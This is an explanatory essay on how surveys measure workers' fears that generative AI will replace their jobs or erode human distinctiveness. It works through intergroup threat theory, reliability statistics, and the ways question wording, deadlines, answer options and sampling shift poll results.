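# Fear of Losing One's Job and One's Unique Position as a Human: How Workers' Anxieties About Generative AI Are Measured

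## The two fears and what a survey question can capture

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or computer code on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made it familiar, and researchers have since surveyed workers in many countries about how they think it will affect them. Two worries appear in the answers. The fear of job replacement is the worry or expectation that AI will take over one's own job or other people's jobs. The fear for human distinctiveness is the worry that AI erodes the abilities, or the standing, that set humans apart. In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, a survey of Polish students, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) write that workers may dread both unemployment and the loss of "one's unique position as a human being".

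A worker can have one fear without the other. Suppose a translator's agency switches to machine drafts. She keeps her job and salary, and the agency has more work than before, so she has no particular reason to expect dismissal. But she now spends her days correcting text that software wrote, and most of it needs little correcting. She used to think that carrying a joke or a tone of voice from one language into another took a person, and she no longer does. If an interviewer asks whether AI threatens her job, she will truthfully answer no, and the interviewer won't learn how her work and her view of it have changed. An invoice clerk may be sure that software will replace him within a year and worry about the rent, but not about what AI means for human uniqueness, since he never saw entering invoices as a specially human accomplishment.

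The translator may feel diminished as a translator, as a human being, or both. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review of what AI can do to workers' health, describes the occupational side, where AI can make it hard for people to identify with their roles. Different respondents will agree with a survey statement about "my profession" than with one about "human beings", because someone can accept that translation has become work for machines and still think humans are special for other reasons.

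Belief in human uniqueness, the conviction that humans have qualities no machine can have, is not itself a fear. Someone who is fully confident in it would seem to have little to be afraid of.

### Threats to what people have and to who they are

Psychologists who study these fears borrow much of their vocabulary from research on relations between human groups, especially on prejudice against immigrants and ethnic minorities. *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK’s mass public vaccination programme* summarizes an early approach, realistic group conflict theory, in which groups that feel they compete for finite things such as money or political power come to see each other's success as a danger, and prejudice follows. The psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan later developed a broader account, intergroup threat theory, which separates two kinds of perceived danger.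 Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, define a realistic threat as tangible harm that an outgroup (a group one does not belong to) seems to pose. A symbolic threat is a danger to the values, norms and identity of one's own group.

Researchers on robots and AI kept the term realistic threat for perceived dangers to jobs, income and safety. Instead of symbolic threat, they mostly use the term identity threat, a perceived danger to who one is. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) took statements that earlier researchers had written about ethnic and national groups and adapted them to robots. Respondents rated statements about robots taking people's jobs and endangering their safety to measure realistic threat. The identity threat statements included one that advances in robotics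 "are threatening to human uniqueness".

The fear of losing one's unique position as a human draws on social identity theory, which holds that people want their groups to be distinct from other groups and so find too much similarity unsettling. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten applied this to robots, arguing that those made to resemble humans blur a boundary that people use to define themselves. They also cite Kaplan's earlier claim that people stopped thinking of chess as a typically human skill once machines could play it. If Kaplan is right, the abilities people see as distinctively human change as machines improve, and a survey statement that names one particular ability will quickly become outdated.

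Realistic threat comes from competition and identity threat from resemblance to humans. Combine harvesters put many farm labourers out of work without resembling people. A chatbot that writes a passable letter of condolence may disturb people even if it takes no one's job.

There is some evidence that people can feel about office software the way they feel about a rival group. The University of Toronto's Rotman School reports five experiments by Xian Zhao, Geoffrey Leonardelli and Xiaoxiao Zhang with more than 2,500 participants in China and Canada. People who imagined getting lower performance ratings than robots saw a greater threat to their jobs from those robots. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants and found that describing an AI as self-governing raised perceived threat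 more than describing it as able to feel. Both sets of experiments rely on imagined or described machines, so they are weaker evidence of how workers feel about the assistant they open every morning, which may seem far more like a tool than a rival.

Researchers also classify some experiences differently. Stephan and Stephan count embarrassment and "feeling inept" among the tangible harms, which makes part of the translator's humiliation a realistic threat. Yang (2026), in *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, instead treats job insecurity as a form of identity threat. She reasons that people express who they are through the activities of their work, so someone who expects to lose the job expects to lose those activities too. This argument has some merit, but it means that two studies may both report an effect of "identity threat" when one measured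 fear for humankind and the other measured fear of dismissal, and readers can tell them apart only by the wording of the questions. Classifying job loss as a realistic threat is simpler and keeps the two fears separate.

Interviews give some support for separating the two fears. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, the researchers connected interviewees' fear that machines will displace human work with threats to safety. They classed unease about machines that act independently, or look and behave like people, as identity threat. However, the researchers sorted these fears themselves, with the same theory in mind.

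### Worry, expectation and job insecurity

A worker who says "I am worried that AI will take my job" is reporting a feeling, while one who says "AI will probably take my job" is making a forecast. Someone who is retiring in the spring may put the chance at 90 percent and not mind at all, while a single parent who puts it at 5 percent may lie awake worrying. When a survey asks workers for this chance as a number from 0 to 100 percent, their answers are subjective probabilities and don't measure how worried they are.

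Researchers on job insecurity have long separated its cognitive and affective forms. Görgens-Ekermans, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity*, define job insecurity as a person's perception that the future of their job is unstable or at risk, whatever the actual danger. The cognitive form is how likely the person thinks a change for the worse is, and the affective form is their emotional reaction, such as concern, worry or anxiety. The researchers used a separate scale for each form with employees in China, Italy, South Africa and the United States, and concluded that future studies need to measure both.

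Job insecurity is broader than the fear of job replacement because it can have any cause, such as a firm losing money, a contract about to run out or a quarrel with the boss. It is also narrower, because it concerns only the job one has now. *The Construct of Job Insecurity at Multiple Levels* collects definitions going back to 1984, all of which involve concern about whether the present job will continue. Zhang, Long and Chen (2026), in *When AI threatens future careers*, point out that this leaves out university students, who have no stable job to lose but can already fear that AI will close off the career they are training for. Some job-insecurity scales cover threats to valued features of a job, such as interesting work, as well as the threat of losing it, so the translator might score high on them.

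Two related terms, AI anxiety and AI awareness, cause confusion. Zhang and colleagues describe AI anxiety as unease about learning to use AI, understanding how it works and interacting with it, as well as about job replacement. Yang describes AI awareness as only the judgment that technology could do one's job. Yang's measure, however, combines how likely replacement seems with how bad it would be. This makes it closer to a measure of fear than likelihood alone would be, though a person can rate both highly and stay calm.

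Researchers must also decide whose job they are asking about. Intergroup threat theory distinguishes threats to a group as a whole from threats to its individual members. Similarly, a survey about AI can ask about the respondent's own job or about jobs or workers in general, and the answers to the two questions may differ.

None of these questions measures the danger itself. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* cites a study in Germany in which people's estimates of the proportion of immigrants predicted hostility towards them, but the actual proportion did not. For AI, the closest thing to an outside measure of danger is AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. The fear workers report in surveys may or may not rise with exposure.

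### Items, scales and reliability

An item is a single survey question or statement together with its possible answers. Items in this field usually pair a statement with an agreement scale, also called a Likert-type scale. Respondents choose a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", and the researcher turns the choice into a number, often from 1 to 7. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, recommend seven points when the answers run between two opposites, as agreement does, and five when they run from none of a quality to a lot of it. Scales with two or three points give less reliable answers, and adding points beyond seven improves reliability little.

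A fear is a construct, something that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from answers. A single item is an unreliable basis for that inference. Some respondents will balk at the word "threat", and "soon" will mean next year to some and next decade to others. Averaging several differently worded items about the same construct cancels out part of this noise. The average is the respondent's score on a scale, a word that here has its other sense of several items combined into one measure.

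Reliability is how consistently an instrument measures, and validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Tavakol and Dennick (2011) state in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* that an instrument cannot be valid unless it is reliable, but it can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten statements about whether AI will change the economy might produce consistent scores without measuring fear.

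The figure that nearly every study reports for reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951. In its standardized form it depends on two quantities, the number of items k and the average correlation r between pairs of items:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the answers to four items correlate at 0.5 on average, the top of the fraction is 4 × 0.5 = 2, the bottom is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and alpha is 0.80. Eight items with the same average correlation give 4 / 4.5, or 0.89. Ten items that correlate at only 0.3 give 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, so a long scale of loosely related items can have about the same alpha as a short scale of closely related ones. Tavakol and Dennick report that the values researchers accept range from 0.70 to 0.95.

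The formula can also be inverted to estimate the average correlation between items from a published alpha. *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items* gives the inverse as r = alpha / (k − alpha(k − 1)). Yogeeswaran and colleagues used five items for each threat and report an alpha of 0.82 for realistic threat and 0.91 for identity threat, which imply average correlations of roughly 0.48 and 0.67. The identity items are more strongly correlated, perhaps because people have one settled attitude or because the statements are close to paraphrases of one another.

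Questions that paraphrase each other can inflate Cronbach's alpha. Tavakol and Dennick mention a recommended ceiling of 0.90, since a higher value may mean that the same question is being asked again in different words. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, tried to measure the effect with three statements about wanting to outperform other students. Their average correlation was 0.749 and their alpha 0.899. After she removed an estimate of the overlap in wording, the correlation fell to 0.561 and alpha to 0.793. Both fell as expected, but the size of the correction is rough because the data came from 37 students and the estimate from an automatic index of word similarity.

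A scale can have a high alpha even if it measures more than one thing. Suppose a researcher combines three items on job replacement with three on human distinctiveness. Items about the same fear correlate at 0.6, and items about different fears at 0.3. Of the fifteen pairs of items, six are about the same fear and nine are mixed, so the average correlation is 0.42 and alpha for the six items is 0.81. Either set of three on its own would have an alpha of 0.82. The researcher could not tell from alpha alone that the total score combines two different fears.

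Such mixtures occur in the literature. *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement* defines "AI threat perception" as a lasting worry that AI might weaken professional value, reduce the need for one's job or speed up the obsolescence of one's skills. Under this definition, the translator and the invoice clerk could get the same score.

Checking validity takes evidence from outside the scale. According to Boateng and colleagues, scores should correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct, correlate more weakly with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity), and differ between groups known to differ on the construct. Discriminant validity matters most for the two fears, and it is hard to establish. In the robot study, respondents' scores on realistic and identity threat correlated at 0.65, so the two scales shared about 42 percent of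 their variation. Yogeeswaran and colleagues treat them as separate constructs, which is defensible at that level of correlation. But researchers who find that one fear is associated with a behaviour have to check whether the other fear explains the association.

### Use of AI tools

The behaviour in question is usually the use of AI itself. Adoption is whether a worker uses generative AI for the job at all, and intensity of use is how often, or for how many hours, an adopter uses it. A fear could affect one without affecting the other, for example by keeping some people from starting but making no difference to those who have started.

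Many questionnaires combine adoption and frequency of use in one measure. Sikorski and colleagues, for instance, offered five answers from "never" to "almost every day or every day" and coded them 1 to 5. This coding gives the step from never to once or twice a year, which is adoption, the same weight as the step from weekly to daily use.

Researchers have mostly relied on two models to explain why people take up a technology. Fred Davis's Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), from the 1980s, centres on perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Respondents say whether a system would improve their work and whether it would be easy to operate. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) compared eight existing models, including TAM, and merged their elements into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). UTAUT keeps usefulness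 and ease of use under the names performance expectancy and effort expectancy, and adds social influence (whether people who matter to them think the respondent should use the system) and facilitating conditions (whether the equipment and support are there).

Sikorski and colleagues note that neither model includes a direct question about losing one's job to the system or about how the system affects one's standing as a human. This was a small omission for the office software of the 1980s and 1990s, but the same abilities that make generative AI useful can also make it threatening. The translator could agree that the machine drafts speed up her work, that the program is easy to use, that her manager wants her to use it and that the agency pays for it. She would look like an ideal user on both models, even though she has more reason to be afraid as the drafts get better.

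## Questions about losing one's job

Unlike TAM and UTAUT, pollsters do ask workers about losing their jobs, usually in a single item, but their results can seem contradictory. In June 2026 Ipsos asked 1,309 employed Americans how AI would affect their own jobs, and only 6 percent chose the answer "AI will replace my job" (*Groundwork Collaborative Survey*, 2026). Six days after that survey's interviews ended, Pew Research Center began a survey of 3,488 adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71 percent of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States.

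Ipsos asked about the respondent's own job, set no time frame and offered five detailed answers. Pew asked about jobs in the whole country over the next 20 years, and respondents could answer fewer jobs, more jobs, not much difference or not sure. Anyone writing such a question has to decide whose job is at stake, what would replace the worker, by when, and how people can answer. Most of these choices greatly affect the result.

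### Whose job

Personal and general questions are easiest to compare when the same people answer both. In *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) report on questions that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added to a monthly internet survey of about 1,300 American heads of household in December 2024 and December 2025. Workers rated the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as worry. Just over 10 percent were worried in December 2025. In the same survey, 60 percent expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce to their industry. The gap was widest in trade, manufacturing and transportation, where 3 percent worried about their own jobs and 65 percent expected layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. In educational services the figures were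 2 percent and 30 percent.

Much of the gap between the share of workers who expect AI to reduce jobs in their industry and the share who worry about their own could arise without self-deception. Suppose ten colleagues all believe, correctly, that one of them will lose their job to AI, but nobody knows which one. All ten should say that there will be fewer jobs, and each should put their own risk at 10 percent, which many people would not call a serious worry. Everyone would then expect fewer jobs and perhaps nobody would report a serious worry about their own, yet none of them would be mistaken. To detect overconfidence, a survey would have to ask what share of the industry's jobs will be lost and compare it with the average risk respondents assign to their own jobs. The Boston Fed's item captures only the direction of change, so it doesn't distinguish workers who expect a handful of layoffs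 from those who expect nearly all the industry's jobs to disappear.

The Ipsos survey has an even wider gap, but its general question is harder to interpret. Asked to choose between two statements about the American economy, 67 percent chose the one saying that AI makes working life worse because it destroys jobs and pushes people to produce more. Someone who expects a more exhausting working day but no job losses would have to choose the same statement, so the figure does not measure fear of job replacement alone.

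Results about losing one's own job depend on how people without jobs are counted. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults in February and March 2026 how worried they were that they could "lose [their] job or see [their] hours reduced" because of AI. It found that 29 percent were very or somewhat worried, 41 percent were not too worried or not at all worried, and 30 percent were not working. Leaving out those who don't work raises the worried share to about 41 percent. Among people aged 65 and over, only 8 percent were worried, largely because most of them have retired. In that age group, 73 percent were not working, and roughly three in ten of those who were working were worried.

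In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,531 adults, 53 percent feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*, 2026). Two months later, Gallup found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their own jobs obsolete (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). The household question covers more people, which explains part of the difference. If respondents worried about each of two jobs in a household independently and at Gallup's rate, 47 percent (1 − 0.73 × 0.73) would worry about at least one. This calculation overstates the effect, because many households have one worker or none, and someone who worries about one job will often worry about the other too.

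Another part probably comes from the low threshold for counting as worried. Reuters describes 37 percent as not worrying about this at all, which suggests that the 53 percent includes people who were only mildly uneasy. The household question may also measure attitudes to AI in general. Worry varied little by age, gender or education, which one would expect to matter if people were judging the danger to particular jobs, but it was 61 percent among Democrats and 47 percent among Republicans. Annenberg's question about the respondent's own job had a similar split, with 35 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans worried.

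The broadest questions are about everyone's jobs. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 71 percent of 4,446 adults polled for Reuters in August 2025 were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". This item is easy to agree with because hardly anyone wants too many people out of work, and a person can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. The word "permanently" narrows the item by excluding people who expect a rough few years followed by new jobs, but reports of the result tend to omit it. HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows* puts in quotation marks a version in which "too many people will lose jobs", which is closer to a forecast of layoffs than a worry about permanent unemployment.

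The table below sets these questions side by side, from the narrowest to the widest.

| Whose job | Survey | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Ipsos, June 2026 | "AI will replace my job", one of five answers | 6% of employed people |
| Own | Bracha and colleagues, December 2025 | "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI", rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | just over 10% of workers |
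| Own | Saad, August 2026 | worried that technology will make one's job obsolete | 27% of workers |
| Own job or hours | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | worried that you could "lose your job or see your hours reduced" | 29% of adults, about 41% of those working |
| Household | Reuters, June 2026 | fear that AI could put self or household member out of work | 53% of adults |
| Industry | Bracha and colleagues, December 2025 | expect AI layoffs or fewer workers in own industry | 60% of workers |
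| Country | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | expect AI's effect on "employment and jobs" over 10 years to be negative | 58% of adults |
| Country | McClain and Park, June 2026 | expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 71% of adults |

The four results about people's own jobs range from 6 to about 41 percent, a wider gap than the one between the industry question and the national ones. The order of the results must therefore depend partly on something other than whose job the question asks about.

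### What does the replacing, and what counts as a loss

Gallup asks about technology, the Boston Fed about AI, and other pollsters about automation. "Technology" covers warehouse robots and self-checkout tills as well as chatbots, so the choice of term could affect workers' answers. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, compared automation with generative AI in a 2025 survey, described in *Worker Expectations about Automation and Generative AI Job Displacement Risk*. On a slider from 0 to 100 percent, workers estimated how likely their employer was to eliminate their job within five years because automation had made the role obsolete, then did the same for generative AI. The shares who put the chance at zero were close, at 36.9 percent for automation and 39 percent for generative AI.

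A difference of two points is small next to the gaps in the table, but it may understate the effect of the wording, because people who have just set a slider for one question tend to set the next one near it. A cleaner test would give each version to a different random half of the sample. SHRM also let respondents give a higher number for generative AI than for automation, although a role that generative AI makes obsolete would seem to be one that automation makes obsolete. It reasons that generative AI also speeds up tasks without automating them, so a firm whose programmers work twice as fast may eliminate some of their jobs without fully automating any of them.

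How a question describes the loss itself matters more. Gallup asks employed people whether they are worried about six things "happening to you, personally, in the near future". In August 2023, 22 percent were worried that their jobs would become obsolete because of technology, and 20 percent that they would be laid off (Gallup, 2023). If obsolescence meant dismissal, worry about layoffs should be clearly more common, because people are laid off for other reasons too. The two-point difference is within sampling error, but worry about layoffs was not clearly more common. Some respondents apparently think that a job can become obsolete without anyone being dismissed, for example because the employer will move them to other work. The translator is in roughly this situation, and she might well say that she is worried about obsolescence but not about a layoff.

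SHRM's question also separates the job from its holder, by telling respondents to answer "regardless of whether or not you are still working in the position". That wording is sensible for forecasting what will happen to roles but poor for finding out who is afraid. Workers may also lack the skills for a job that survives. A 2026 survey by the testing company ETS and The Harris Poll, summarized in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026), found that 58 percent feared becoming obsolete because they lacked needed skills. That is more than twice Gallup's 27 percent, but Gallup applied the word "obsolete" to the job, while the ETS survey applied it to the worker.

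The most widely quoted figure comes from a general question about future AI use in the workplace, not one about job loss. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* reports that 52 percent of workers surveyed by Pew Research Center in October 2024 felt worried about such use. Pew did not ask why, as Daily Herald's *American workers are skeptical AI will help them on the job* (2025) points out, and a person might be worried about surveillance, errors or dull work. Another question in the same survey comes closer to job loss by asking about respondents' own job opportunities in the long run. On that question, 32 percent expected AI to lead to fewer opportunities, 6 percent expected more, and 31 percent thought it would make little difference.

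The two Pew questions even give different results about which workers are more anxious. Among workers with at least a bachelor's degree, 57 percent felt worried, compared with 48 percent of other workers. But workers with a postgraduate degree were less likely to expect fewer opportunities for themselves (24 percent, against 35 percent of those with a bachelor's degree and 33 percent of those with less education). Worry barely differed by income, but 37 percent of lower-income workers expected fewer opportunities, compared with 26 percent of upper-income workers.

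### By when

Few pollsters use the same deadline. Gallup asks about "the near future", SHRM about five years, Annenberg about ten in its general question and Pew about twenty. Losing a job is more likely over a longer period, so estimates of the risk should rise with the deadline even if workers' views of AI are the same. If a worker sees a 10 percent chance of losing the job to AI within five years and thinks every year equally risky, the chance of keeping it for twenty years is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The same belief therefore implies a risk of about 2 percent over the coming year and 34 percent over twenty years.

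The Boston Fed's first survey suggests how much real respondents' answers depend on the deadline in the question. For *Shaping the Future of Work*, Bracha and Tang (2025) asked respondents in December 2024 whether AI would affect their financial well-being. About 10 percent expected it to leave them worse off within 12 months, and about 21 percent within one to five years. The paper also says that everyone who expected to be worse off in one to five years expected it within one year, but the first group is about twice as large as the second, so presumably the paper means the reverse. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey of the same month, which did not mention a cause, 24 percent expected to be worse off in a year and 22 percent in five.

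Bracha and Tang take the similarity of the two five-year figures, 21 and 22 percent, as consistent with AI being a major factor in Americans' longer-term pessimism. This seems too strong. Different people answered the two surveys, and similar totals don't mean that the same kinds of people are pessimistic in each. The Boston Fed survey also presented AI to respondents as a possible cause. Some who agreed that AI would hurt their finances might have named only rent or medical bills if asked an open question. The comparison of the one-year and five-year questions within the Boston Fed survey is more convincing, since the same people answered both and both asked about AI.

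Retirement also complicates questions about long periods. A 60-year-old can expect to have stopped working well before 2046, so a question about the next 20 years makes sense for the country but very little for that person's own job. Pew's respondents aged 65 and over, who presumably have less personally at stake, were somewhat less likely to expect fewer jobs (63 percent) than those between 30 and 64. Gallup's "near future" has a different problem, because the answers don't show how soon each respondent had in mind.

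### Where worry begins

Gallup offers two answers, worried and not worried. The Boston Fed uses a five-point scale and counts the top two points as worried. Allwork.Space's *Long-Term Fears Build as 60% of U.S. Workers Say AI Will Cut More Jobs Than It Adds* (2026) describes a survey in which 51 percent of American workers were worried about losing their jobs to AI or automation in 2026. Ten percent were extremely worried and 19 percent moderately worried, which leaves 22 percent with some milder degree of concern. Depending on the cutoff, the same question could produce a figure of 10, 29 or 51 percent.

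These figures help reconcile the results of the personal questions in the table. The 10 percent who were extremely worried match the Boston Fed's 10 percent from the month before, and the 29 percent who were at least moderately worried are close to Gallup's 27 percent. Perhaps people who can only choose between "worried" and "not worried" say "worried" when they are moderately so. The match may be a coincidence, because the surveys differ in the deadline and cause of job loss they ask about and in how they found their respondents. Still, the difference in answer options is a simpler explanation than Gallup having reached nearly three times the share of frightened people that the Boston Fed did.

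Forecasts depend on the available answer options in the same way. The 6 percent in the Ipsos survey chose the statement that AI will replace their job. The other four options all implied that the job would survive, so none of the five suited someone who thought replacement was quite possible. The two most popular were that AI would improve the job by helping with some tasks (34 percent) and that it would not affect the job (34 percent). Gallup (2026) allowed degrees of likelihood in a separate survey of workers, and roughly 19 percent in early 2026 said AI was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their jobs. The Ipsos options also cover effects that a question about replacement alone would miss. Twelve percent expected AI to make some of their tasks harder, and another 12 percent expected it to make the job less fulfilling or satisfying. The translator belongs in the last group, but a yes-or-no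 question about losing her job would put her in the same category as people whom AI hasn't affected.

Pollsters also differ in whether they let respondents give no opinion. In 2026, 14 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure what AI would do to the number of jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) counts "not sure" answers separately from skipped questions and keeps both in the total. If it left out the unsure, the share expecting fewer jobs would be about 83 percent instead of 71. In Pew's October 2024 survey of workers, 17 percent had not heard of AI use in the workplace and so could not forecast its effects. Among those who had heard of it, about 39 percent expected fewer opportunities for themselves, compared with 32 percent of all workers surveyed.

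### Percentages, means and medians

Subjective probabilities avoid some of these problems. "Somewhat likely" may mean 20 percent to one person and 60 percent to another, but "20 percent" should mean the same to both. Researchers can also average the answers across people and choose a cut-off afterwards. SHRM's main finding is that a clear majority of respondents put the chance of losing their job to automation or generative AI within five years at 10 percent or less. This result is based on 9,146 of the survey's 20,262 respondents, those who worked in the 46 occupations with at least 100 respondents each.

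A majority at 10 percent or less does not conflict with an average of 20 percent, the figure that Hartley and co-authors report from their own survey. Suppose ten workers give these answers, in percent:

0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50, 100

The ten answers add up to 200, so the mean is 20 percent, though seven of them are 10 percent or less. The median, the value with half of the answers on either side, is 7.5 percent, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The two highest answers account for 150 of the 200 points, and so for three quarters of the mean, but changing them doesn't affect the median as long as they stay above the sixth answer. If the worker who said 100 had said 60, the mean would fall to 16 percent and the median would still be 7.5.

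| Summary of the same ten answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 20% |
| Median | 7.5% |
| Workers who see some chance (above 0) | 7 of 10 |
| Workers at 10% or less | 7 of 10 |
| Workers below 10% | 5 of 10 |
| Workers who think it more likely than not (above 50%) | 1 of 10 |

A newspaper could truthfully report either that 70 percent of these workers think AI might take their jobs or that only 10 percent expect it to.

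If the ten workers' estimates are right on average, the expected number of lost jobs is ten times the mean of 20 percent, or two. The median can't be used to calculate this total, so an economist who wants the workers' collective forecast needs the mean. The median better describes a typical worker and is less affected by people who push a slider to 100 out of bitterness or carelessness. SHRM reports medians for occupations. The median chance of displacement by automation was at least 20 percent in seven of the 46 occupations, five of them in computer and mathematical work. For generative AI, five occupations reached 20 percent, four of them in the same field. The next four occupations on the automation list had medians of only 11 to 12 percent, so the medians for computer workers were well above those for most other occupations.

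People rarely have exact percentages in mind, so they round. An estimate of 2 or 3 percent usually becomes 0 or 5, so the 37 to 39 percent who answered zero in SHRM's survey should not all be counted as certain that their jobs are safe. Many probably meant that the chance was too small to think about, although SHRM describes them as believing that it is 0 percent. Rounding also makes results jump when a cut-off falls on a popular number. In the invented example, seven workers are at 10 percent or less but only five are below 10 percent, because two chose exactly 10. SHRM's slider lets people choose 11 or 12, but the last digit may reflect where the slider happened to stop.

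Fifty is the most troublesome round number because some people use it to mean that the event is as likely as not, and others to mean that they have no idea. The second group belongs with Pew's "not sure", but their answers to a percentage question count as high estimates. If the worker at 50 in the example had no idea, and the researcher left the answer out, the mean of the remaining nine would be 16.7 percent and the median 5. Researchers can ask those who answer 50 whether they meant an even chance or were unsure. Otherwise, they can't interpret a cluster of answers at 50, which pulls the mean upwards in any group whose typical estimate is low.

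It is unclear whether workers' percentages are related to the actual danger. SHRM reports that its occupational medians are strongly correlated with its own measure of each occupation's risk of displacement by automation. But SHRM built that measure mainly from other answers in the same survey, so it is partly comparing workers' opinions with workers' descriptions of their jobs. Bracha and Tang compared the share of workers in each industry who worried about losing their job to AI with the share of firms in that industry planning to use more AI, taken from a separate, large government survey of businesses. The correlation was 0.37, in the expected direction, but there were too few industries to rule out chance (a correlation that strong would turn up 18 percent of the time if there were no relationship).

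### Random samples and volunteers

A margin of error assumes that the respondents are a random sample, meaning that every member of the population had a known chance of selection. Gallup comes close by dialling random telephone numbers. Its August 2026 survey reached 1,200 adults, of whom 507 were employed (Gallup, 2026). Ipsos recruits a standing panel by drawing home addresses at random, and it supplies a tablet and an internet connection to members who lack them. This matters for a study of AI because people who are not online may see the technology very differently from those who are.

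Many cheaper surveys use opt-in panels, whose members signed up on a website to take surveys, often for small payments. Nobody knows what chance a given worker had of ending up in such a panel. Researchers can weight the answers so that age, sex and education match the census, but weighting can't correct for differences they haven't measured, such as how comfortable people are with computers, which is an obvious weakness in a survey about software. Opt-in panels also attract some people who click through the questions for the money, and their careless answers distort rare responses more than common ones. If only 6 percent of people truly expect AI to replace them, and 5 percent of respondents pick one of five answers at random, the random answers add a percentage point to the 6, but they would hardly affect a result near 50 percent.

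SHRM had about forty times as many respondents as Gallup had workers in 2026, but people in some occupations were much more likely to take part than others, and SHRM says its results are not nationally representative. The 46 occupations in its analysis supplied 45 percent of its respondents, while they hold nearly 32 percent of American jobs. SHRM's numbers are useful for comparing occupations and for the shape of the distribution, but not for estimating the share of all American workers who hold a given expectation.

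Even a good random sample gives imprecise results if it is small. For 507 workers, a result of 27 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points by the textbook formula, 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 507). The true margin is somewhat larger, because weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others', which reduces precision. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67 for its 1,320 respondents, so they give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 790 people. Estimates for subgroups are less certain still. Gallup found in 2023 that 36 percent of workers with household incomes under $50,000 feared technological obsolescence, against 17 percent of those above $100,000, but the lower-income group consisted of 80 people.

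### What has changed over time

The best-known polls asked about different things, so the rise and fall in their figures does not show how fear changed over time. In October 2024, 52 percent of workers were worried about AI in the workplace. In August 2025, 71 percent of adults were concerned about mass unemployment. In June 2026, 53 percent of respondents were fearful about their own household.

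Researchers can measure a change in worry only by repeating a question in the same words. Gallup has the longest series. The share of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete was 13 percent in 2017, 15 in 2018, 17 in 2019, 15 in 2021, 22 in 2023, 20 in 2025 and 27 in 2026. The 2017 question said "obsolete or unnecessary", and Gallup later dropped the last two words. The longer version should, if anything, have been easier to agree with, so the rewording can't have caused the rise.

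With about 500 workers in each survey, a difference between two years has to be roughly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The changes before 2021 and the dip from 22 to 20 percent are smaller than that, while the two jumps of 7 points are slightly larger. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023), which covers the first jump, reports that only the worry about technology rose significantly among the six worries on Gallup's list, so a general loss of confidence in the labour market does not explain the increase. Nearly all of it came from college graduates, among whom the share who were worried rose from 8 to 20 percent, while the share among workers without a degree stayed at about 24 percent. This is what one would expect if ChatGPT, which appeared between the two surveys, had changed what "technology" brought to mind. An accountant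 answering the same question probably thought of a factory robot in 2021 and of a program that could write an accountant's emails in 2023.

Other pollsters who repeated their own questions also found rises. The Boston Fed's share of workers worried about losing their jobs to AI rose from 5 percent in December 2024 to just over 10 percent a year later. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain that rise, even if only 800 of the 1,300 household heads were working. The rise among people with doctorates, from none to 14 percent, is weaker evidence because the sample included few of them. Pew's share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, with the largest increase among people under 30, from 61 to 73 percent. These surveys differ in almost every choice described in this section, but they agree that the fear of job replacement has grown. Their agreement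 is better evidence than any one series or any single level, since levels depend heavily on the wording of the question.

Single questions track individuals less well. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. It did not repeat its questions about jobs, but it repeated one about whether AI's overall effect on the country would be positive or negative. The share expecting a negative effect went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within sampling error. Yet the correlation between each person's first and second answers was only 0.64, so many people had changed their answers, in opposite directions that largely cancelled out. Some had changed their minds. Others probably gave a slightly different answer because they were in a different mood or read the question differently.

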